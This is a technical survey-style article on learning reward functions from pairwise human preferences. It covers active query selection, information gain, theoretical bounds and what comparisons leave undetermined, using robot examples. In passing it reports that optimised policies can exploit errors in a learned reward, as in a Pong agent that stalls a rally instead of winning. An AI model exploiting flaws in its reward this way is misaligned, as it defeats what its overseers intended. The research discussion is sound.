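# Learning preferences from a few chosen questions: data efficiency and generalisation to new tasks

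## Learning what someone wants from a few comparisons

Preference-based reward learning finds out what a person wants from a machine by showing them two behaviours at a time and asking which is better. From these choices, a program estimates a reward function, which scores every possible behaviour, and the machine then acts so as to score well. The approach suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify. Hardly anyone could write down a formula for considerate driving, and guiding a seven-jointed robot arm through a good example by hand is awkward even for experts, but most people can watch two clips and choose. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that each choice carries at most one bit of information. Much research therefore goes into active selection, in which a program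 chooses each question for how informative its answer is likely to be, instead of choosing at random.

Two papers from 2017 set the pattern for most later work. Learning from comparisons was already some years old, and Akrour and colleagues had combined it with active selection of questions in 2012, on small problems. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied active selection to continuous motion. Their program generated pairs of simulated drives, each chosen so that the person's answer would rule out as much as possible of what they might still want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on people's choices between clips one or two seconds long, then used its scores to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Their approach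 grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard stage in training language models.

### A mug, a laptop and a person

A robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, past a laptop and a person. It could take many paths and has no record of which ones the person likes, so it shows the person two of them in simulation and asks which is better. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ran an experiment much like this, first with simulated people and then with twelve real ones.

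The question is a query. Each path is a trajectory, meaning one complete stretch of behaviour from start to finish; for a language model, a trajectory is a whole written answer. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that may matter to the person. Merker and colleagues used four for the mug: its distance from the person, its distance from the laptop, its height above the table and how upright it stays. The weights, written w, are the numbers that say how much each feature counts. The simplest reward function multiplies and adds:

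R(trajectory) = w · features = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Learning what the person wants then means learning a short list of numbers. The example query below uses invented values scaled from 0 to 1, with height reversed so that a larger value means a path closer to the table.

| Feature | Path A | Path B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the person | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 |
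| Closeness to the table | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uprightness of the mug | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Reward | 7.0 | 5.8 | |

Path A stays far from the person and passes near the laptop, and path B does the opposite. Someone with these weights prefers A.

The linear form is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) criticises it as too inexpressive, and it is easy to find preferences it cannot represent. One participant in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) wanted a robot kept away from a stove, but added, "Past a certain distance, I don't care where the robot is." No single weight on distance can express that preference unless a designer builds the cut-off into the feature by hand.

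### From answers to weights

People do not always pick the option that scores higher, because they misjudge, stop paying attention, or find the two paths nearly equal. Researchers usually allow for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison. Roboticists often call the same idea Boltzmann rationality.

P(person picks A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

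The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. In the table the gap is 1.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so this person would choose the wide path about 77 times in 100. With a gap of zero, both choices are equally likely, and with a gap of 3, the person would choose the option with the higher reward about 95% of the time.

Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the ranking of paths unchanged but make the predicted answers nearly certain. The overall size of the weights therefore measures the person's consistency, not their taste. For this reason, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, limit the length of w to one. Merker and colleagues do the same and put consistency into a separate multiplier. (The weights in the table are 5.5 times a vector of length one, roughly 0.73, 0.37, 0.18 and 0.55.)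 The formula also has a known flaw, because it predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap grows. Real people make mistakes on easy questions too, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random.

Before the first answer the learner has a prior, a set of probabilities over possible weights. Each answer changes them by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at the start. The list in the table, (4, 2, 1, 3), puts people first and gives path A a probability of 0.769. The other, (2, 4, 1, 3), puts the laptop first and gives path A a probability of 0.354. If the person picks A, the probability of the people-first list rises to 0.769 / (0.769 + 0.354), or 68%. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to 82%. These updated probabilities are the posterior.

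A third candidate, (4, 2, 1, 0), describes someone who does not mind at all if the coffee spills. It gives path A the same 77% as the people-first list, because both paths keep the mug equally upright. No number of answers to this query could therefore distinguish the two lists. Identifiability is the problem of which weights a set of comparisons could determine, given enough answers, and it depends on the queries as well as on the person.

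Real weights vary continuously, so no program can list every candidate. Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples from the posterior with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends most of its time where the probability is high, and use the samples' average as the estimate. A program can use the same samples to score possible next queries, commonly by information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights from one answer.

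### Acting on the estimate

The estimated reward is then used to choose behaviour. For the mug, a program can score a bank of stored paths and take the best. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) learned two rewards, each from a different way of choosing queries. They optimised one trajectory for each reward and asked participants which trajectory suited them better. This is a stricter test than predicting a few more answers, because it judges the behaviour the person would actually get.

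Larger problems call for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It adjusts a policy, the rule that turns situations into actions, until the policy earns a high reward. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective:

maximise: expected reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for each possible response have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because optimising a policy too strongly for an imperfect reward can lead it to exploit errors in that reward. The same risk applies to the mug, since optimisation tends to favour extremes and the path with the highest estimated reward may be unlike any the person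 compared.

### What counts as few

With a handful of hand-picked features, ten or twenty answers can be useful. Merker and colleagues asked for ten per task, Bıyık and colleagues for fifteen per method and Hirota and colleagues for twenty. The researchers in the mug study gave participants four objectives to work to, so they could score the estimate against a known target, but participants did not have to work out what they themselves wanted. Other robot tasks took more answers. Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 queries on each of two tasks, and judged about 70 enough for safe and sensible driving and about 100 for tossing a ball at a basket. They composed queries in batches of ten, which in the driving task cut the computing time from 79 seconds per query to about 5. Batching required some extra questions, because each query was chosen without the answers to the others in its batch.

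Neural reward models need at least hundreds of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons on each simulated robot task to perform nearly as well as training on the true reward, and 5,500 on each Atari game, with more mixed results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect.

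For language models, "a few" comparisons means tens of thousands. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of ordinary training on 200,000. But a reward model made the choices in place of people, and selecting which questions to ask was only one of several changes to the training that together produced the gain.

The spread makes sense given how much there is to learn in each case. Ten answers carry at most ten bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. That is enough to estimate four weights roughly. Liu and colleagues describe reward models for language that apply the same linear formula to features taken from inside the language model. LLaMA 7B, a model of modest size, has 4,096 of these features, and none has a name that people could use to discuss it.

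### Four kinds of transfer

A reward learned in one setting (the source) is usually meant for use in another (the target). People use "generalisation" to describe at least four different changes of setting, and evidence that a reward generalises across one is only weak evidence that it generalises across the others.

The smallest change is to new trajectories in the same setting. For example, the robot works at the same desk for the same person, with the same arm, but picks up the mug from a different corner. Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation by generating 50,000 paths from 5,000 random pairs of start and end points, then scoring the estimate on the fifth of the paths they had kept out of the queries. Generalisation can fail even in the same setting if behaviour shifts during training. When Christiano and colleagues used only queries from the start of training, the reward model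 captured only part of the true reward. In the game of Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

The next kind of change is to the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions, or to the robot itself. A reward function transfers better than a policy in this case. A preference for keeping hot coffee away from people still applies to a robot with a longer arm, but a rule about how far to turn each joint does not. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that rewards remain valid under small changes in the environment that would make a policy fail. But a new arm also makes new paths possible, and choosing among them may depend on features that hardly varied before. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) studies a minimal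 version of this problem, in which the reward's fifteen weights stay the same but ten of the fifteen features follow a different distribution in the target. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns from expert demonstrations rather than comparisons. It chooses the dynamics under which the expert performs, to reveal the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter in other environments.

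A robot that learned its weights while carrying a mug may later have to carry a knife. Several participants in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* said that the sharper the utensil, the further it should stay from the person, so the weight on distance that was right for the mug is wrong for the knife. A fixed list of weights can handle this only if some feature combines sharpness with distance and somebody asks about that feature. The same problem arises when a language reward model learns from comparisons of one sort of text and then has to score another.

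Finally, a new person may want something different. Bıyık and Sadigh found that most of their ten drivers wanted much the same thing, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road. On the tossing task, the learned weights fell into four groups, partly according to which basket people were aiming for. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, lists both "speed up" and "slow down" as preferences.

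A learned reward can fail under these changes for different reasons. With a new path or a new arm, the right weights stay the same, and success depends on whether the person's answers determined the weights that matter in the new setting precisely enough. With a knife or a new person, the right weights may be different, and learning the old ones more precisely won't reveal them. A reward that suits one person and annoys the next is therefore not evidence that the questions were badly chosen.

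### The claim under test

The claim is that targeted questions reduce the number of answers needed but give a narrower estimate, one that is accurate on the features the queries varied and little better than the prior on the rest. Sadigh and colleagues came close to this claim at the outset when they observed that the learned reward "strongly depends on what environments and trajectories were experienced" in training. They took this as a reason to choose the queries actively, but it is an equally good reason to worry about what the chosen queries leave out.

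A fair test of whether chosen queries give too narrow a picture of someone's preferences compares them with the same number of random queries, rather than with complete knowledge, because ten random queries may also miss a feature that matters. Choosing queries also doesn't always save data. Christiano and colleagues chose the queries on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most, and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

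In one condition of the mug experiment, Merker and colleagues told people which neglected feature to attend to, and their simulated people then answered as if no other feature existed. When only one feature had been neglected, the estimate improved quickly over the first few queries and then got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight on that feature, and because the weight vector has a limited length, the weights that had been correct shrank. The twelve real participants stopped after ten answers, when the explanations were still helping.

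## Why well-chosen questions need fewer answers

The answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, and only if both options were equally likely beforehand and the person chooses reliably. If a program can already predict the answer with 95% confidence, the answer adds at most 0.29 bits, and if the person is guessing, it adds nothing. Active selection needs fewer answers because it avoids questions that would yield far less than one bit.

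### Halving a circle

Suppose that only two features matter and the person never makes a mistake. The program then has to learn only the direction in which the weights point, because nothing else about the weights affects the ranking of paths. Before the first answer, that direction could be anywhere within 360 degrees.

The person prefers path A to path B exactly when w · (features of A − features of B) is positive, where w is the vector of weights. In the picture, each query is a line through the centre of the circle of possible directions for w, and the answer rules out the half-circle on one side of that line.

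If every new line halves the remaining arc, the arc shrinks from 360 degrees to 180, then 90, then 45. After ten queries it is about 0.35 degrees wide (360/1024).

Ten random lines leave an arc of about 33 degrees on average. The first random line does as well as a chosen one, because any line through the centre halves the circle, but later lines often miss the remaining arc. We can calculate the average by treating the two opposite points where each line meets the circle as one. This turns the circle into a loop of 180 degrees, on which each line is a single random point. The ten lines and the true direction make eleven points, with an average gap of 180/11 degrees between neighbours. The remaining arc consists of the two gaps on either side of the true direction, so its average width is 360/11, or about 33 degrees.

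By the same reasoning, n random queries leave an average of 360/(n + 1) degrees, so matching ten bisecting queries would take 1,023 random ones. Most of those would be wasted. After the first ten, only about 18% of further random lines would cross the remaining arc, and the program could work out the answers to the rest without asking. Ten bisecting queries yield ten bits of information, while ten random ones yield about 3.8 on average.

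### Why real savings are smaller

People make mistakes, and they make more of them on the queries that halving requires, because a line through the middle of a narrow arc corresponds to two paths that the person likes almost equally. Suppose the largest possible gap between two rewards is 3, which under the Bradley-Terry model means 95% reliable answers. Once the plausible directions span only 20 degrees, the gap is just 3 × sin 10°, or 0.52, even if the person's true direction is at the edge of the arc. The person then picks the better path 63% of the time, and the answer provides less than a twentieth of a bit of information. After this, uncertainty falls roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Chosen queries can still be better than random ones, but by a roughly constant factor instead of one that keeps growing.

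Extra features also reduce the advantage of chosen questions, at least early on. Ten bits narrow the range of possible values for a single angle by a factor of 1,024. With four features there are three angles to learn, and the same ten bits narrow each range by a factor of about ten. With fifteen features the factor is about 1.6. When there are many features, fewer of the early random queries are redundant, too. The first fifteen random queries about fifteen features almost always test independent directions, so every combination of answers is possible and the program cannot deduce any answer from the earlier ones.

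Finally, a program can only ask about trajectories that it has or can generate, and the pair that would halve the remaining possibilities may not exist. If the pool contained only twenty evenly spaced lines, six well-chosen queries would be enough to narrow the arc to 9 degrees, and no further query could narrow it more. Robotics researchers often use large pools for this reason. Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories before asking any questions.

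### Volume removal

To choose queries when answers are noisy, a program needs an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which extends the halving idea. Bıyık and Sadigh write the score as:

min( E[1 − P(person picks A | w)], E[1 − P(person picks B | w)] )

E is the average over the current posterior. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of that answer under w. This shrinks the total probability, and the amount lost before the program rescales the total to one is the "volume" removed. The formula scores a query by the smaller of its two possible losses. If people never made mistakes, the best query would halve the remaining possibilities.

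The formula has a serious flaw when answers are noisy. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Every w predicts a 50% chance of each answer to such a query, so either answer removes half the volume. No query can score higher, because the two losses always add up to one. But the answer gives no information about w, because all the candidate weights lose the same share of their probability and rescaling restores the previous posterior. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually stopped at some other query before reaching one of these.

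Pairs that are almost identical score nearly as well. If all that is known about someone's preferred robot speed is that it lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal can select a question comparing 4.9 with 5.1. A perfectly reliable answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

### Information gain and easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain instead. A program can calculate this expected fall in uncertainty from predicted answers alone:

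information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in a two-way choice, measured in bits. It is one when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, after averaging over everything the person might want. The second is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the program knew what the person wanted. The formula works because the answer reveals exactly as much about the weights as the weights would reveal about the answer. It also takes little computation, since the program needs only one predicted probability for each sample from the posterior.

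The table below compares four queries when there are two equally likely hypotheses about what the person wants. The last row is the earlier coffee mug query, with the people-first and laptop-first weights as the hypotheses.

| Query | P(A) under hypothesis 1 | P(A) under hypothesis 2 | H(average) | Average H | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses disagree sharply | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
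| Nearly identical paths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer already predictable | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Mug query | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the program cannot predict which path the person will pick, but the person will find the choice easy under either hypothesis. One answer raises the probability of the hypothesis it supports from 50% to 95%. In the second row, the program again cannot predict the choice, but this time the person is also unsure and picks at random. Volume removal scores the two queries equally. Information gain scores the first higher without a separate rule about difficulty, which is why Bıyık and colleagues describe their method as asking easy questions.

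In simulations of four tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal on every task. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially on the early queries, but only slightly fewer than with random queries. Human participants found the information-gain queries easier than the volume-removal ones, and in the driving and ball-tossing tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. The human study did not include random queries, so it showed that information gain improves on volume removal, but not how many answers either method saves. Both the simulations and the human study tested the learned rewards only in the tasks that the queries came from.

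Choosing the best whole sequence of queries in advance is computationally intractable, so programs normally pick one at a time. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this loses a limited amount of information, because earlier answers can only reduce the information expected from a later query. If the program chooses from a finite pool and estimates the probabilities accurately, picking three times as many queries one by one will give at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence. If each query is assigned a penalty in bits, diminishing returns also mean that the program should stop as soon as no query is expected to provide more information than its penalty.

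All of this depends on the assumed model of human choice. If people find a comparison hard for reasons the model leaves out, such as a confusing camera angle, the formula will still treat it as easy. The formula also counts every bit of information about the weights equally, including bits that make no difference in the task where the reward will be used.

### Batches and comparisons with random queries

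Bıyık and Sadigh chose their queries in batches of ten to save computing time. The ten highest-scoring queries are often nearly identical, so the second answer mostly repeats the first. They compared four ways of composing a batch. The simplest takes the top ten. Two others group high-scoring queries into ten clusters and take one from each. The fourth, successive elimination, starts with the top 200 and repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar queries until ten remain.

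They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which reaches 1 when the two point the same way. On a simple artificial problem, learning was fastest when queries were chosen one at a time and slowest when they were chosen at random. Successive elimination was the best of the batch methods on average. Across all five simulated tasks, the batch methods clearly beat random selection. Choosing one at a time did poorly on two of them, a lunar lander and the ball-tossing robot, probably because the search for the best query got stuck. Alignment is a broader measure than the accuracy of predicted answers, because it reflects an error in any weight. But each task stayed the same throughout. The people in the study also answered only actively selected queries, so we can't tell from their answers how many queries selection saved.

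*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* compared chosen and random queries with real people. Ten participants taught a robot arm to play mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score that only the participant knew. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot. The method modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which can represent nonlinear preferences and estimates the uncertainty for each possible shot. After 15 chosen queries, the model correctly predicted 74% of participants' answers to a separate set of random queries, compared with 62% after 15 random ones. Participants rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with chosen queries and 5.1 with random ones. The difference in accuracy is uncertain because each person answered only five test queries, so it amounts to 37 correct predictions out of 50 instead of 31.

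A third condition used chosen queries with a linear reward. Its accuracy was also 62%, and participants rated its final shot only 3.4. Choosing the queries well did not make up for the linear reward, which always favours an extreme speed or angle. It therefore could not represent a preference for a target in the middle, and the queries covered only the edges of the range.

The simulations in the same paper show that the measured saving depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car that shuffles back and forth or a robot that misses the ball. If the test set consists mainly of such trajectories, random queries can look as good as chosen ones or better, because they mostly concern dull behaviour too. The researchers therefore rejected test trajectories that were too similar to those already included. This gave unusual behaviour more weight, although every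 test trajectory still came from the same simulator as the queries.

### Tracking uncertainty in a neural network

Calculating information gain requires samples from the posterior, which are hard to obtain for large models. The computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of queries. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, found that on a ten-dimensional test problem a Gaussian-process method ran out of memory after 650 queries. Neural networks scale better but have thousands of weights or more, and ordinary training produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of separate copies, as Christiano and colleagues did, but this is slow.

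Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty in only a small part of the network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward model on eight answers and records how its weights change. It then finds the 200 directions that account for most of that change and confines all later learning to them. The posterior becomes a bell curve over 200 numbers. The method updates this curve after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The update shifts the curve's centre in proportion to how surprising the answer was and narrows its spread. The program can then draw 100 complete networks from the curve and use their predictions to calculate the information gain of each candidate query.

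Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, including walking machines, a hand twirling a pen and an agent in a maze. The program asked simulated people 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and they got about 5–15% wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other ways of tracking uncertainty, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble.

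Choosing the questions contributed little to this success. PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random queries, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble clearly benefited from chosen queries, but even then it did no better than PreferenceEKF with random ones, so the choice of estimator reduced the number of answers needed more than the choice of questions did. The acquisition function also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose the queries whose average prediction had the highest entropy, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries. This rule uses only the first term of information gain, so it does not avoid queries that the person would answer almost at random.

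The held-out answers concerned trajectories from the same recordings as the queries. Zhou and Biyik also used the learned rewards to train policies, again on the same recordings. These policies performed as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with real answers from a crowd of people, none of the five methods predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the people, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

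### How many answers theory requires

Mathematical bounds on the number of answers show what drives the cost. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that learns a linear reward and a policy together. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the following number of queries is enough to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible:

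κ × d³ / ε²

Doubling the number of features, d, multiplies the bound by eight. Halving the permitted error, ε, multiplies the bound by four, the same square-root law that applies to the circle when answers are noisy. The factor κ measures how flat the curve relating reward gaps to answers can become. When one option is far better than the other, almost everyone chooses it, so the answer reveals little about the exact size of the gap. If gaps never exceed 3, κ is about 22, and it grows exponentially with the largest gap.

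This is an upper bound, and actual tasks may need far fewer answers. A second version of their algorithm collects many pairs of trajectories and asks only about those that most reduce the overall uncertainty in the weights. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, it matched or exceeded the versions without selection while asking far fewer questions. The task's built-in reward supplied the answers, and the pole and cart stayed the same throughout. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite a proof that, on the hardest problems, any method that performs as well during learning must ask a question in at least a fixed fraction of rounds, so such savings are not always possible.

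Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, derive a bound that adapts to how difficult a particular problem is. Their program has a fixed pool of pairs and must learn which option is better in every one. For each pair it keeps a confidence interval around the reward gap. Once the interval excludes zero, the program knows which option wins and has no reason to ask about that pair again. Many earlier methods ask wherever the interval is widest, even if it lies entirely above zero. The main term in Zhao and Jun's bound is:

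ρ* = min over ways of dividing up the queries, max over pairs of (uncertainty in the pair's gap) / (the pair's gap)²

The uncertainty is a variance that depends on how the program divides its queries among the pairs. The pair with the highest ratio determines how many queries are needed, so the best division minimises that ratio. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. If no gap exceeds 3, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, although their full upper bound also includes logarithmic factors and the queries used in a warm-up phase.

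One of the paper's examples shows how much the choice of questions can reduce the number of answers needed. Each of d pairs tests a different feature, and every gap is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A method that chooses questions only by interval width keeps querying all the pairs until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. A method that drops each pair once it is settled needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 answers against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

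This advice differs from the case for easy questions because the two methods have different goals. Choosing questions by information gain aims to learn as much as possible about the weights from each answer, and a near-tie often reveals little. Zhao and Jun's method aims to rank every pair correctly, so it uses most of its answers on near-ties, where people are least reliable. In their example, only repeated questions about the near-tie can settle its order. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the use. A robot loses very little by picking the slightly worse of two almost equal paths, but Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model for language should capture fine distinctions as well as find the best response.

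Their guarantee assumes that the linear reward is correct and that no pair is exactly tied. It also requires the program to repeat every question from its main phase, because the confidence intervals are valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers. For real data, Zhao and Jun used a simpler method without this repetition. They tested it on held-out pairs from the language dataset that supplied the questions, and on new responses to held-out prompts from the same dataset.

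The guarantee also covers only the pairs in the pool. A program can rank all of them correctly and stop while its estimate of some weight is still poor, if none of those rankings depended on that weight.

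## What a set of answers leaves undetermined

A robot can rank every pair in its pool correctly and still choose badly in its next job. Suppose it puts away dishes for an owner who cares about speed, tidiness and gentleness, and the true weights on these are (2, 1, 3). In the kitchen where the robot asks its questions, its gripper always closes with the same force, so gentleness never varies. After many answers, the robot estimates the weights as (2, 1, 0).

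### A feature that never varied

Each answer depends only on the reward gap, w · (features of A − features of B). A feature that is the same in both options, such as the uprightness of the mug, cancels out of that gap. The true and estimated weights therefore predict the same answer for every pair in this kitchen.

The owner then moves house and buys a robot with an adjustable gripper. The new robot starts with the same estimate and can empty the dishwasher in two ways.

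| Option | Speed | Tidiness | Gentleness | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and rough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow and gentle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The robot picks the fast, rough option, but the owner would have preferred the other. The old answers put no limit on how bad this mistake could be, because an owner whose weight on gentleness was 300 would have given the same answers.

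More answers from the old kitchen would not show how much gentleness matters, however well the queries were chosen, because no pair there differs in gentleness. If a few pairs did, a program that chooses queries to maximise information gain would probably find them sooner than random selection would.

The problem is subtler when two features always change together. If every faster path is untidier by the same amount, each difference is a multiple of (1, −1, 0), and the answers determine only the weight on speed minus the weight on tidiness, which is 1 for this owner. Weights of (2, 1), (5, 4) and (0, −1) on the two features all fit, although the last pair describes someone who dislikes tidiness.

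Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make the point precise for linear rewards. They take the weights that make the observed answers most likely and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(average over queries of [(estimated w − true w) · (features of A − features of B)]²) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of answers and C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap over only the queries the program asked. For the dish robot, this error is zero even though the weight on gentleness is wrong by 3. A feature that barely varies is nearly as troublesome. If gentleness differed by 0.1 in each query instead of 1, estimating its weight equally well would take roughly 100 times as many answers.

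Zhu and colleagues also show that, for any number of answers, there are problems in which acting on the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 in reward on average. They propose pessimism, which gives lower scores to options that the data cover poorly. The loss then shrinks as answers accumulate, provided that the data cover the right options well enough. In the new kitchen, they don't. If the plausible weights on gentleness run from −5 to 5, a pessimistic robot scores the gentle option at −5 and still picks the rough one. Pessimism helps the robot avoid options that look good only for lack of data, but it doesn't help the robot learn that an unfamiliar option is better.

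### Three ways to arrive at zero

The estimate (2, 1, 0) does not show why the last weight is zero. There are three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

| Reason for the zero | Plausible weights | Effect of another query |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the data: the owner compared rough and gentle handling and had no preference | Close to 0 | Narrows the range slightly |
| Left at the prior: some pairs vary gentleness, but the robot has not asked about them | As wide a range as before the first answer | The right query narrows the range a lot |
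| Impossible to determine from this kind of data: no available pair varies gentleness | As wide a range as before the first answer | None |

An estimated weight can easily be zero without any evidence for that value, because posterior samples spread evenly on both sides of zero average to zero. The spread of the samples shows whether the data determined a weight, but not whether a better question could determine one that is still unknown. To find that out, a program has to check whether any pair it could show differs in that feature.

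Knowing that a weight is still at the prior can be useful. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for a simulated world that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The reward leaves out lava, but the robot then has to cross a world that is 5% lava. The robot treats the reward as evidence only about the world it was written for, so its weight on lava stays uncertain, and a risk-averse planner avoids the lava. For the dish robot, the same caution was a mistake because the unfamiliar thing was good.

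The reported spread can also be wrong. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares methods of learning from demonstrations on a grid of nine squares, one of which is an obstacle. One of them, AVRIL, rated the obstacle no worse than most other squares. The demonstrator never stepped on the obstacle, but AVRIL could not learn from this because it ignores how moves lead from one square to the next. Its posterior was also far too narrow, and gave the true rewards of both the obstacle and the goal a very low probability. A method like this can make a weight look well determined when the data gave no information about it.

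### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

So far, a reward has been a score for a complete path. Reinforcement learning usually builds that score by adding up rewards for single steps, and different step rewards can produce the same totals. The best-known example is potential shaping. It assigns each state, meaning each situation the robot can be in, an arbitrary number Φ called its potential, and changes the reward for every step:

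new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1, and the potential is 5 when the robot is holding a dish and 0 when it is not. Shaping then adds 5 points for picking up a dish and subtracts 5 for putting it down, so the total stays the same for any path that starts and ends empty-handed. People comparing such paths would give the same answers under the original reward and the shaped one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the dynamics.

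Unreachable states also create ambiguity. If the robot cannot open the top cupboard, none of its paths include breaking the china inside, so comparing those paths cannot reveal how bad that would be.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that these are the only two ambiguities when people compare complete trajectories and answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The potential must be the same at every starting state. Their result assumes unlimited answers to every possible query, so real data always leave more undetermined.

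Comparing fragments of any length removes the ambiguity from potential shaping, because a fragment can be a single step or no step at all. If someone prefers a step to no step 77% of the time, the reward for that step is log(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2, but few people could answer such a question sensibly. The one- or two-second clips used by Christiano and colleagues fall between complete trajectories and arbitrary fragments, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what clips of restricted length can determine.

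These results depend on people making mistakes. How often someone picks the worse of two options shows how far apart the rewards are. If they never do, their answers show only how the options rank. Suppose a broken glass is worth 0, a chipped one either 1 or 9, and an intact one 10. Error-free answers would be the same in both cases. But a robot may have to choose between a method that always chips the glass and one that breaks it half the time and otherwise leaves it intact. The second method is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice only if a chipped glass is worth 1.

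*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small problems in which a complete set of error-free answers fits a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour. This result assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. If they instead judge it by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, error-free answers can identify a suitable reward. What a set of answers determines therefore depends partly on how people judge clips, which researchers have to assume.

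A two-option question also doesn't show why someone is undecided. A person who finds two paths equally good and a person torn between a fast path and a safe one may both pick each path half the time. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "equivalent" and "incomparable" to the possible answers and learn a separate score for each objective. This reveals the conflict, but in their model, swapping all the speed scores with all the safety scores leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so the answers alone cannot show which score is for speed and which is for safety.

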